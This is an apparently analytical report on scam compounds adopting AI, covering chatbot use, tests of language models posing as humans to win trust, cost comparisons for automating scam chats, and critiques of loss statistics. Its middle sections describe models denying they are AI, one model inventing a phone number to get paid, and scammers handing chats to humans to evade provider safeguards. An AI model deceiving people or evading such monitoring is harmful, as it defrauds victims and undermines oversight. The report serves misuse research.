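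Cheap forced labour discouraged compounds from replacing workers with AI, but not from giving workers AI tools. Trafficked workers still cost less than API use, and a free chatbot makes each of them more productive. This largely explains why compounds gave chatbots to their workers so quickly and have been so slow to let software run the chats alone.

Fear of surveillance probably didn't delay adoption much. It kept workers off Chinese models, but ChatGPT was available and did what they needed. The fear might have mattered more if American providers had been better at keeping scammers out.

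Other criminals were less enthusiastic. Sophos' *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (November 2023) reported that some cybercriminals doubted language models were useful for their attacks and worried about using them. The drug trade still makes limited use of AI. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from TRM Labs, the blockchain analytics firm that traced the payments to 007TG, found that drug sellers use AI mainly for marketing. Their customers warn one another about online markets that look AI-made, which they take as a sign of poor security.

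These differences make sense given what each group needs. A hacker needs code that works, and a drug buyer wants evidence that the seller is competent. A romance scammer needs friendly, fluent small talk in a foreign language, which ChatGPT could produce from the start.

### How the sources distort the dates

Interviews with survivors tend to make adoption look later and current practice look less advanced than they are, because survivors can describe a compound only as it was before they left. Okindo, for example, got out in April 2025, and his story appeared that September. Survivors can misremember dates as too early or too late, as with the Burmese worker. Chat workers are also unreliable sources on what the programmers were building.

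AI providers see the actual requests, but only from accounts they have caught, and they publish late. OpenAI began issuing reports on misuse in February 2024 and published its first scam case a year later. By then, ChatGPT had been out for more than two years. Sophos had published the screenshot 18 months earlier, so anyone relying only on OpenAI's reports would have dated the start of the practice at least that much too late.

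OpenAI also depends on leads from others. It banned one cluster of accounts possibly linked to a Cambodian scam after a lead from Meta, and began the Poipet investigation after one from WhatsApp. It found three more accounts after the Associated Press shared its reporters' findings. A rise in published cases may simply mean that companies are sharing more information.

Companies that sell security or analysis, such as Sophos and TRM, have a reason to make the threat look large and growing. Sophos published a screenshot that readers can judge for themselves, but TRM's index is harder to check. It rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, and scams were the only type of crime to reach the "mature" level. The score combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it and how sophisticated the use is. A score of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of criminals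 use AI, and combining different measures would have produced a different number.

TRM also found that the share of scam reports mentioning AI has grown about 25-fold since 2022. Many of those mentions came from victims who had asked ChatGPT whether they were being scammed, so TRM sensibly removed them, which left growth of about 13-fold. The remaining reports still include scams that merely used AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" platforms, which scammers can run without any AI. The comparison also starts in 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot, so even modest use today would look like an enormous increase. On the other hand, TRM rightly notes that the count is too low because many victims never find out that AI was involved.

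The same report says that conversations with victims have moved from scripted human operators to AI chat, and that deepfakes increasingly replace human stand-ins on video calls. These claims go further than the evidence from the compounds. OpenAI's Poipet case, published less than three weeks earlier, involved people using ChatGPT for their messages, and recruiters were still advertising for human models in October. TRM's tracing of payments to 007TG is better evidence than its index, because other analysts can look up the transactions.

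The most widely repeated figure on the pace of adoption comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. UNODC (2024) reported an increase of more than 600%, to more than seven times as many, in "mentions of deepfake-related content targeting criminal groups" on the platforms it monitored in the first half of 2024. A chart caption on the Nigerian news site Reuben Abati (2024) makes the method clearer, describing a count of deepfake keywords in selected underground Telegram markets and forums in Southeast Asia from February to August.

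So the UN was mostly measuring talk and advertising. A vendor who posts the same advertisement ten times adds ten mentions even if nobody buys anything. A team that has used a face swap program every day since buying it in 2023 may not be counted at all. The announcement also gives no starting number, and a rise from 10 mentions to 70 would mean much less than one from 10,000 to 70,000.

UNODC itself encouraged the wrong reading by presenting the count as showing a rise in deepfake crime. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* then left out the word "mentions" and reported a 600% increase in deepfake-related content connected to criminal activities. The figure is evidence that vendors were promoting deepfakes to criminals much more heavily by mid-2024. That fits with Haotian receiving its first known payments in October 2023, but the figure can't show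 how many compounds were using the tools.

### Comparison with lawful workplaces

Compounds adopted chatbots faster than the average American workplace, though perhaps no faster than offices that do similar work. All 34 insiders reported daily use in the compounds little more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. TRM reports that generative AI reached 53% of the US population within three years of the launch, but that figure covers any kind of use, including by people who tried it once at home. For use at work, Di Girolamo cites a June 2025 Gallup survey in which the share of US workers using AI had nearly doubled in two years. That share can't have started much above half, so around half of American workers, and possibly far more, were not using AI at work in mid-2023.

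However, this comparison makes the compounds look quicker to adopt AI than a fairer one would. Gallup's figure covers workers in general, many of whom rarely write on the job, while most of a compound's staff spend all day typing messages to strangers, often in a language they barely know. The closest lawful equivalent is a customer-service centre that handles foreign customers by chat, and a national average shows little about how quickly those centres adopted AI. A compound's managers can also order everyone to use a tool and punish anyone who doesn't. In addition, the 34 insiders are not a random sample.

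Up to mid-2025, chat workers probably adopted AI more quickly than the wider economy did, though Di Girolamo writes that the scam industry is "no different" in its growing use of AI. Gallup's figure is now a year and a half old, and lawful workplaces may have narrowed the gap since.

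## Whether AI can replace the human scammer

Compounds may have kept people in the chats because software couldn't build the trust that romance baiting depends on. In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether it could by having a person and a language model each befriend the same volunteers for a week.

### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to text with two partners over WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a member of university staff. The volunteers did not know that the other was an AI agent, a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps.

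Both partners played similar invented characters and followed a seven-day plan that the researchers drew from scam playbooks and victims' chats. The conversations were platonic and text only. The agent wrote its messages mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept notes on earlier days, texted in a casual style and could start conversations. The researchers instructed it to deny being an AI.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading site. Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the human's. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) also reports how much the volunteers said they trusted each partner in questionnaires, with average scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the agent and 3.31 for the human. If the volunteers had trusted both equally, a gap at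 least this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007).

The agent's clearest leads were in emotional trust and in how connected the volunteers felt. Its lead in reliability was less certain (p = 0.076, above the usual 0.05 threshold). One volunteer called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive". The volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Some of that may reflect how often each partner wrote rather than how charming they were, but a worker with 100 chats open would also have trouble keeping up.

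A few volunteers briefly suspected the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and volunteers accepted this. According to Greenberg, only one volunteer realised without help that a partner was an AI. Yet when the researchers told volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have had clues all week but no reason to look for them, in which case a simple warning might protect some targets.

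### Weak points in the comparison

Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the university staff who filled that role had only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive, so the staff probably did worse than a compound worker would.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that real scam workers already use ChatGPT, while the experiment's staff apparently wrote their own messages. A company deciding whether to automate would have to compare the agent with a worker who can paste in equally warm text, and the experiment didn't include one.

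The human and the agent also recommended different apps: the human a puzzle game, and the agent a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it claimed to have coded. People may be more willing to try a friend's own program, as a favour, than to try a game. The researchers used different apps so that volunteers would not notice two identical requests. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have shown how much the choice of app mattered.

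Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but in a sample this small, that depends on whether the same people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If even one of them did not, p rises to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

The volunteers had to chat every day, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored the agent's first message. They also knew that a university had arranged the chats, which gave them a reason to trust both partners. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest. The results leave them out, though a scammer would also lose targets whose interest faded within a week.

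Finally, nobody risked any money. Installing a free app takes a minute, and the researchers say the 46% does not predict how many people would have lost money. A week is also shorter than most courtships, though longer than the four days Koorimannil had.

The experiment is good evidence that a language model could pass as a person for a week with people who weren't expecting an AI, but much weaker evidence that the model builds trust better than a scam worker does. A company might not need the model to be better, though, if it were about as good and cost less.

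### Tests with newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human volunteers and a newer model. Newer models should be better at conversation, but their makers have had time to add safeguards. Anthropic told Greenberg that the old model was no longer available and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the investment pitch, rather than the friendly chat that comes first. When they tested Opus 5 in 2026 with instructions to pose as a human, it never identified itself as an AI when simply asked, but it did when told that the deception was unethical.

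*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, November 2026) tested a scam as far as the payment, but with simulated victims. Ten current models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half of it in advance if the buyer hesitates. Each model also played the buyer, with a personality that ranged from credulous to guarded. The seller's instructions described the job plainly and never used the word "scam".

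The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok always refused. The guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model played the seller.

These rates don't apply to real people. The buyers were instructed to want the furniture, and were told what would persuade them to pay and that the chat was a simulation. A three-turn chat about furniture is also very different from a courtship. The test does show that many current models will ask a stranger for money under false pretences when a user tells them to, so a company that wanted to automate its scams would have several models to choose from.

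### A half-automated dating agency

The fake dating service for Indonesian men shows how much of the work one Cambodian network had automated by early 2026. OpenAI could see both the network's ChatGPT accounts and its API use, so it could tell roughly which steps people handled and which ran automatically.

The scammers first used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis", supposedly an exclusive dating and escort service. They aimed the ads at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The automated receptionist gave each man who clicked a menu of types of women and relationships to choose from, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code.

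On Telegram, workers using ChatGPT handled part of the conversation, and software that called OpenAI's models directly handled the rest. OpenAI does not say how the work was divided. The receptionist persona became more romantic and sexually explicit, then offered the man a dating site membership. The site's news feed included AI-generated announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes.

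The "mentor" who took over used ChatGPT to write and translate messages about a series of paid "missions". The man might have to buy a VIP card, support a "chosen girl" in a competition or put down a hotel deposit, and each mission cost more than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a fee to get one more large payment. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case closed.

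The part that clearly ran without people was short and easy to script. The men had already clicked on an advertisement, and the receptionist only had to keep them interested long enough to send them to Telegram. Few customers would be surprised to find a bot doing that job. The network also still had a human "Reception Team", and managers tracked its performance alongside that of other departments. The case is therefore weak evidence that software can handle the Line stage.

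The apparently small loss per victim may help explain why this network automated some of its work. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' own messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If both figures are right, the average victim lost perhaps a few hundred dollars. A romance-baiting victim can lose a hundred times as much, enough to justify weeks of a worker's time that a loss of a few hundred dollars would not cover.

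### The search for a fully automated scam

In an end-to-end automated scam, software would handle everything from first contact to payment, with no human in the chat. Gressel and colleagues had heard of companies automating the Hook, but had no reports of one automating all of the Line or the whole scam. They did see more automation of the early Line over the year before they wrote.

More recent accounts also describe people doing the chatting. In *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), insiders describe the same everyday uses of ChatGPT as in the earlier study. The paper dates its interviews from 2022 to 2026, but the total is 145, as before, so it may contain little new testimony. In July 2026, OpenAI described no automated chatbot in the Poipet network, which was advertising for human "chatters". The tools Eric Huber demonstrated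 at Black Hat in August also needed a human worker.

A fully automated scam would be hard to detect from any of these sources. Survivors can describe only companies that used workers, and OpenAI can't see a scam that runs on another company's model or on a downloaded one. It is reasonable to conclude that full automation was not common in the compounds by mid-2026, but not that nobody had tried it.

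### What an automated chat would cost

The insiders who said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than an API saw cost as the main barrier to automation. Gressel and colleagues give no prices for the labour or the API, but Squire reports what the furniture chats cost at current prices, which allows a rough check of the AI cost.

Four of the models, including DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron, cost less than half a cent per payment for the seller's side of the chat, or roughly 0.15 cents a message at about three messages per chat. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents per payment, mainly because few of its chats ended in payment. Averaged over all its chats, it cost about 1 cent a message.

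A courtship would cost more per message. AI providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and for each reply the model has to read the persona, notes on earlier days and the recent conversation. The agent in the seven-day experiment also used a model for several tasks besides writing. Suppose all this makes each reply ten times as expensive as in Squire's test.

Suppose also that one worker keeps 100 chats going and sends 20 messages a day in each. That makes 2,000 messages, or one every 29 seconds over a 16-hour shift, which is probably close to the most a person could do. Replacing this worker for a 30-day month would cost:

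| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies cost the same as in Squire's test | $90 | $600 |
| Replies cost ten times as much | $900 | $6,000 |

The worker's cost is harder to estimate. The company pays for recruitment, food, a bed, a desk and guards, but little or nothing in wages. If these costs came to $500 a month, the worker would be cheaper than the model in three of the four cases.

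Ransoms can make a human worker cheaper than AI. Koorimannil paid about $5,300 for his release. If a company held someone for a year and then collected that much, the ransom would cover about $440 of the $500 a month, leaving a cost of $60 a month, less than even the cheapest AI in the table. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the syndicates "also get money for those people as well".

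The insiders' statement is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the choice of model and the actual cost of a captive. It was probably more plausible when they made it, in late 2024 or 2025, because API prices were falling. The table also leaves out the programmers needed to build and maintain the system.

But labour costs may not decide whether AI replaces human scammers. The Bangladeshi worker's contract set him a quota of about $11,000 a month. If he met it, replacing him with free software would save the company $500 a month, but that saving would be wiped out if the software brought in 5% less than he did. If the software brought in 10% more, the company could pay $900 a month for it and still come out ahead. Quotas are a poor guide to how much workers actually bring in. Even so, a company would have good reason to care more about how much money an AI agent brings in than about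 its price, and no one has published a measurement of how much one brings in from real victims.

The example also assumes that the company would use AI only to produce as much chat as the one worker it replaces. At these prices, a 30-day courtship with 20 replies a day would cost about $1 to $60, so the company could also afford to pursue people it now drops.

### Why companies may keep people

The insiders were most confident that people would keep running the Sinker stage. It requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's mood, and the senior staff who run it also manage the fake trading site and the money laundering. Gressel and colleagues expect this stage to stay human even if software takes over the rest.

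Models can improvise somewhat. In Squire's test, a model called Kimi often made up a phone number when the guarded buyer asked who the seller was. It did so in 16 conversations and got paid in all of them, but at most $70 was at stake each time. When a victim is about to send $100,000, one clumsy reply could cost the company more than months of automating the Sinker would save. Few people do this work, so replacing them would save little.

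Scam companies have another reason to keep a person for the end of the scam. Mirsky told Greenberg that if a human takes over before money comes up, the AI provider sees only friendly conversation. The provider's safeguards then have much less to detect.

People also still make the video calls, even when they use face-swapping software. The agent in the experiment never had to make one, because the rules banned calls and voice notes. If a target had asked for a call after a week of chatting, the agent might have found that much harder to handle than any question about whether it was an AI.

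An agent that can write to thousands of people also needs social media or messaging accounts to reach them, and platforms ban accounts that behave suspiciously. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up profiles with purchased IDs costing $70 to $100 each, so one ID could cost more than a month of AI conversation with a target. A company can use an account for many targets, but if it sent ten times as many messages, it would presumably lose accounts faster. A company already short of accounts would therefore gain less from cheap AI conversation.

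### What could push companies to automate

Police raids give companies a reason to automate apart from the price of a reply. Hundreds of captives in one place are hard to hide or move, whereas a company can run an AI agent from anywhere. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that scammers could now work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment".

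Some networks are already moving to smaller sites. The Financial Action Task Force, the global money-laundering watchdog, found that they were replacing large, fortified compounds with apartments, houses, hotels and leased office floors, sometimes disguised as outsourcing or marketing firms (Deccan Chronicle, *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations*, 2026).

Some scam companies have responded to raids by splitting their workers into small teams in places such as flats. This could favour automation, since a team of ten has more use for software that does the work of fifty people. But companies can also take their workers with them when they spread out, and others have built new compounds. Raids make captives riskier and more expensive to hold, but they don't force a company to give them up.

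Falling prices and competition also encourage automation. Some syndicates employ their own AI specialists, so they could test an agent on a few hundred targets without changing anything else. If one of them earned more that way, its rivals would probably copy it. Gressel and colleagues go further and call full automation inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the Sinker will probably stay human.

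A gradual change like the one at the dating agency seems more likely than sudden replacement. Software could first handle the opening messages and routine small talk, and pass a chat to a worker when the target asked for a call or became suspicious. If it wrote half the messages, one worker could do the work of two. The company could then hold half as many workers or pursue twice as many targets.

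### What each outcome would mean for trafficking

If scam companies still need people to chat with targets, they will still have a reason to traffic them. Chatbots have already widened the pool of possible captives to include people who don't speak the target's language. They could also increase demand for workers. If AI helps each worker bring in more money, a company may want more workers, as long as it has enough targets.

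If AI agents took over the Hook and the Line, companies would need far fewer captives, since those two stages occupied 87% of staff in the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. The remaining jobs, such as video calls and the Sinker, depend on charm or experience, and companies already fill some of them with people who apply and negotiate their pay. Greenberg notes that automation could reduce trafficking but make the scams much harder to track. West calls the compounds "our big window" into what the scammers do. Much of that information comes from survivors, and an operation with no captives would have no escapees to describe it.

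Automation would not necessarily free the people already inside the compounds. A company with no more use for a worker could still demand a ransom or sell the worker to another company. Those who get out may have no money or passport. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported on workers left stranded in Cambodia after the government's campaign to shut down the scam centres.

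## How much AI adds to what the scams take

No one has published a scam operation's takings from before and after it started using AI. The most quoted figure comes from a January 2026 analysis by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The analysis, which Asia Times republished, compares operations that paid AI vendors with operations that apparently didn't. Scams with a payment link to an AI vendor took $3.2 million each on average, against $719,000 for the rest. This 4.5-fold gap could appear even if the tools did nothing, so it isn't a reliable measure of AI's uplift, meaning what an operation achieves with AI beyond what it would achieve without it.

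### What Chainalysis compared

Suppose a compound manager buys Haotian's face swap software for $1,998 in cryptocurrency. To link that payment to a scam, an analyst has to identify the owners of both wallets. The vendor's wallet is presumably easier to identify, because customers need an address to pay. Victims, and sometimes captives, can lead analysts to scam wallets. Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that Chainalysis had traced a ransom paid by someone held in KK Park to a wallet that also contained hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

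Chainalysis counted a scam as AI-linked if it had a visible blockchain link to Chinese vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell face swaps, other deepfake tools or language models. The comparison covers cryptocurrency scams in general, not only those run from compounds.

| | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total takings | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
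| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Many operations in the "no visible link" column also use AI. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and the workers around Okindo who used the free version of ChatGPT paid nothing. If AI does raise takings, having AI users in both groups narrows the gap between them. The 4.5 figure could therefore underestimate the uplift, though there are stronger reasons to think it is too high.

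### Why the gap need not be uplift

Large operations have more use for these tools. A company with 300 workers can keep a face swap laptop in use, while three people in a flat may rarely be asked for a video call. Price probably matters less, since even an operation taking $518 a day would take in enough to cover Haotian's yearly fee in four days.

Suppose that AI has no effect on takings, and that out of 100 operations, 20 are large and take $4 million each, while 80 are small and take $0.3 million each. If 60% of the large operations and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools, there are 12 large buyers and 4 small ones. Those 16 buyers take $49.2 million in total, or about $3.1 million each. The other 84 operations take $54.8 million, or about $0.65 million each. The average buyer takes 4.7 times as much as the average non-buyer, only because large operations are more likely to buy the tools.

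The example also comes close to another Chainalysis finding. Koven reported that 76% of AI-linked scams were high in both daily takings and daily transfers. In the example, 12 of the 16 buyers (75%) are large.

None of this shows that AI has no effect. With different assumptions, the same gap appears when AI doubles the takings of every operation that buys it:

| Assumed conditions | AI has no effect | AI doubles takings |
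|---|---|---|
| A large operation's takings without AI | $4 million | $3.2 million |
| A small operation's takings without AI | $0.3 million | $0.24 million |
| Share of large operations that buy AI | 60% | 35% |
| Share of small operations that buy AI | 5% | 10% |
| **Resulting average for buyers** | $3.1 million | $3.2 million |
| **Resulting average for the rest** | $0.65 million | $0.69 million |
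| **Ratio** | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Chainalysis's averages don't show how much more likely large operations were to buy AI in the first place, so they aren't enough to choose between the two columns.

A link is also easier to find when the operation is larger. An operation with thousands of victims probably has more wallets that analysts know about, and it buys more. If a large and a small operation bought the same face swap, analysts would be more likely to notice the large one's payment.

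Chainalysis's results for other tools suggest that this kind of selection is strong. It found that scams using phishing kits, which are ready-made fake websites for stealing passwords and card details, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some of the kits probably cost less than $500, and it is hard to believe that buying one turns a scam that would have made $10,000 into one that makes nearly $7 million. More likely, the buyers are professionals, and the "regular" scams include many that barely got started. The same kind of comparison could easily produce a figure of 4.5 for a tool that adds little.

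### Wider reach or better persuasion

Chainalysis interprets the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers handle more victims at once, and the larger takings as a sign that it makes scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further and describes "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations and did not follow the same ones over time.

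At first sight, the daily figures suggest that AI helps scams more by extending their reach than by making them more persuasive. AI-linked scams received about nine times as many transfers as other scams and about nine times as much money. Dividing the money by the transfers gives a similar transfer size for both groups, $138 for AI-linked scams and $133 for the rest.

That division isn't valid, because the takings figure is a median and the transfers figure is an average, which a few very large operations can pull far above the median. The result also looks too low, since Chainalysis puts the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times as much. The two ratios may both be near nine by coincidence.

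Even two proper averages wouldn't settle the question. An operation could receive nine times as many payments because it wrote to nine times as many people, because a larger share of them paid, or because each victim paid more often. Only the first is wider reach, and it could come from having nine times as many workers rather than from AI. Separating these explanations would require a count of the people each operation contacted, which the ledger doesn't contain. The best experimental evidence on persuasion, the seven-day test by Gressel and colleagues, can't separate them either because nobody in it risked any money.

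Chainalysis's yearly figures are also hard to attribute to AI. The average payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Total takings rose much less, from about $12 billion to at least $14 billion, though Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to pass $17 billion as it identifies more wallets. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to 5 or 6 million, whereas wider reach should have increased it. Impersonation scams, in which the scammer poses as an official or a company, also grew about fifteenfold, and the payments to them became much larger. That change in the mix of scams could raise the average without any one type becoming more convincing.

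### What the UN's loss estimates cover

The UN's estimates of regional scam losses seem to show the sort of jump that AI might cause. UNODC estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025, which also covers Australia and New Zealand, is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion.

The UN agency treats the difference as growth. South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) quotes its report on "the dramatic scaling of this criminal economy" and adds that losses at least tripled. Losses tripled if we compare the top of each range. But the bottom of the new range is only 2.4 times the top of the old one, and the top of the new range is 6.3 times the bottom of the old one. So even if the two estimates had measured the same thing, the growth would be very uncertain.

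The estimates differ in scope, but the addition of Australia and New Zealand explains little of the rise. The two countries have roughly 33 million people, who would have had to lose around $1,550 each in a year to account for even the smallest possible gap between the ranges, about $51 billion.

A change of method could matter far more. FCCT's *A new perspective on the criminal ecosystem in Southeast Asia* (2026), the notice for the report's launch, promised a "comprehensive estimate" of scam operations, which suggests a broader count than before. Estimates of fraud also depend heavily on how they allow for unreported losses. If victims report $10 billion in losses, an analyst who assumes this is half the total will estimate $20 billion, and one who assumes it is a tenth will estimate $100 billion. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) cites figures that are similarly far apart.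 Losses reported to the FBI came to more than $16 billion in 2024, while the Global Anti-Scam Alliance put worldwide losses to scams at more than $442 billion in 2024–25.

UNODC's analysts know how they made both estimates, so their willingness to compare them is some reason to think that losses rose, but not enough reason to rely on any particular multiple.

The totals also don't measure what the compounds take. Seneviratne (2026), who reported from the launch, describes the 2025 figure as losses by the region's population. Some of that money went to scammers with no connection to a compound, since the agency attributed only "a high proportion" of the 2023 losses to Southeast Asian crime groups. The totals leave out victims outside the region. UN News (2026) reports that Americans lost $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in Southeast Asia.

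Estimates of what the criminals take are quite different from estimates of what victims lose. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* cites a conservative estimate by the United States Institute of Peace that the region's syndicates steal $64 billion worldwide, which is less than the UN's figure for victims in one part of the world. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026) also lists ransoms and payments for trafficking services among the compounds' four main sources of revenue, and no count of scam losses includes these.

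Even a reliable growth figure wouldn't show how much of the growth came from AI. Some of the compounds' workers were already using chatbots in 2023, so the earlier estimate isn't a baseline without AI. Other things changed as well. Koroleva mentions smuggled satellite equipment for scam operations and shared services for moving money, which would help a compound whether or not it used a language model.

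The agency does name AI translation as one reason scammers can reach new audiences. But Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the region's largest losses in the past two years were in China, South Korea and Taiwan. A Chinese-speaking scammer needs no translator to defraud someone in Shanghai or Taipei, so translation, the compounds' most common use of AI, can't account for much of the money lost in China or Taiwan. Translation software has evidently not made language skills useless either, since recruiters still advertise for staff who speak German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian or English.

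### What would measure the uplift

Analysts could estimate what AI adds by comparing an operation's daily takings in the six months before it first paid for a tool with those in the six months after. They may already have much of the data, because the payments to Haotian and 007TG have dates and some of the buyers' wallets are known. Looking only at the first few weeks would miss part of the effect, because a courtship can last for months before the victim sends any money.

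A before-and-after comparison would still credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway, since a company may buy new software because it is expanding. The analysts would therefore need to compare buyers with similar operations that had not yet bought the tool. Suppose a buyer's takings rise from $5,000 to $8,000 a day, while those of a similar operation without the tool rise from $5,000 to $7,000. The buyer would probably have reached about $7,000 without the tool, so the tool's uplift is $1,000 a day, or 14%, rather than the 60% rise in the buyer's own records. If the buyer's workers had already been pasting messages into ChatGPT, the 14% would measure only what the new software added over copying and pasting, not the whole effect of AI.

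Studying a change that the scammers didn't choose would be better still. When 007TG closed in December 2025, its customers all lost their software at the same time, whether they were growing or shrinking. If their takings then fell relative to those of other operations, that would be decent evidence that the software had been earning them money. But analysts know only a few of 007TG's customers, and those customers could switch to a rival product. Trading on Tudou Guarantee also stopped at about the same time, which may have hurt some operations more than others.

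The comparison group would also have to cover the same weeks, because scam income varies over the year. Koven showed that income from romance baiting drops noticeably during the seven-day public holiday for Chinese New Year. The size of that drop might also be worth tracking. Software can keep running through the holiday, so if the drop shrank over several years, that would be some evidence that people were doing less of the work. The evidence would be weak, because some victims are also busy with their families that week.

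Wallets can't show how many workers it took to earn the money. Researchers would need a company's internal records for that, such as the lead files and performance reports kept by scam software suites, which police may find on computers seized in raids. The most useful records would come from a company that gave a tool to some teams before others. They could show how many people each team wrote to, how many replied, how many paid and how much they paid. Researchers could then tell whether the tool helped teams reach more people or persuade more of the people they reached. Takings per worker would be a much fairer comparison than takings per operation, because a company doesn't raise them simply by being large.

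Some of AI's benefit to scammers may not appear in their takings. A company that can use AI to put a worker with no English on American targets may take the same amount as before but spend less on recruitment, so its profit rises. Adding up every company's gains from AI could also overstate how much more victims lose. If two companies are writing to the same person and the one with better software gets her savings, its takings go up, but she would have lost the money to the other company anyway.

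## What the case implies for forecasts of AI misuse

Within months of ChatGPT's release, people began predicting how AI would change crime, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. Forecasters were mostly right about what scammers would use AI for. Their predictions about losses are harder to judge, because losses can rise for many reasons besides AI, and the boldest predictions have no deadline.

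### Predictions and outcomes

Europol, the EU's police agency, published an early forecast of AI misuse, *ChatGPT*, in March 2023. It warned that "dark LLMs", models trained to produce harmful output, might become a key criminal business model, as quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Europol*. Two years later, according to SpaceDaily, the agency wrote that fully autonomous AI could lead to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks".

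In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It expected AI to help unskilled criminals most with social engineering (manipulating people into doing or revealing something) and not at all with lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network). The NCSC was also almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to "anyone willing to pay". In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the agency called fully automated advanced cyberattacks unlikely in that period and thought skilled people would have to stay involved.

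The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Biometric Update reports that Deloitte's conservative figure is about $22 billion. A separate Deloitte forecast covers authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, as they do in romance baiting.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
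|---|---|---|
| Europol, 2023: "dark LLMs" may become a key criminal business | None | Partly right: selling AI to criminals is a business, but compounds mostly use ordinary commercial models |
| NCSC, 2024: unskilled criminals gain most in social engineering, and vendors sell them tools | About January 2026 | Right |
| NCSC, 2024: unskilled criminals gain nothing in lateral movement | About January 2026 | Too cautious by the end of the period |
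| Deloitte, 2024: US fraud losses of $40 billion | 2027 | Too early to score; slightly below the predicted path |
| Deloitte, 2024: AI email fraud of $11.5 billion if criminals adopt AI aggressively | 2027 | Too early to score; far below the predicted path |
| Deloitte: push payment fraud of $14.9 billion, from $8.3 billion in 2024 | 2028 | Too early to score |
| Europol, 2025: criminal networks run entirely by AI | None | Impossible to score; no known case in the compounds |
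| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely, skilled people still needed | 2027 | Too early to score; the part about skill looks doubtful |
| Gressel and colleagues, 2025: full automation of romance baiting is inevitable | None | Impossible to score; no known case |

Deloitte's $40 billion forecast must cover fraud of all kinds, with or without AI, because the FBI didn't publish a separate figure for AI until its report on 2025. Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud by how much generative AI might help it, then assumed growth rates for different levels of adoption, so the growth rates depend partly on the judgement of Deloitte's staff.

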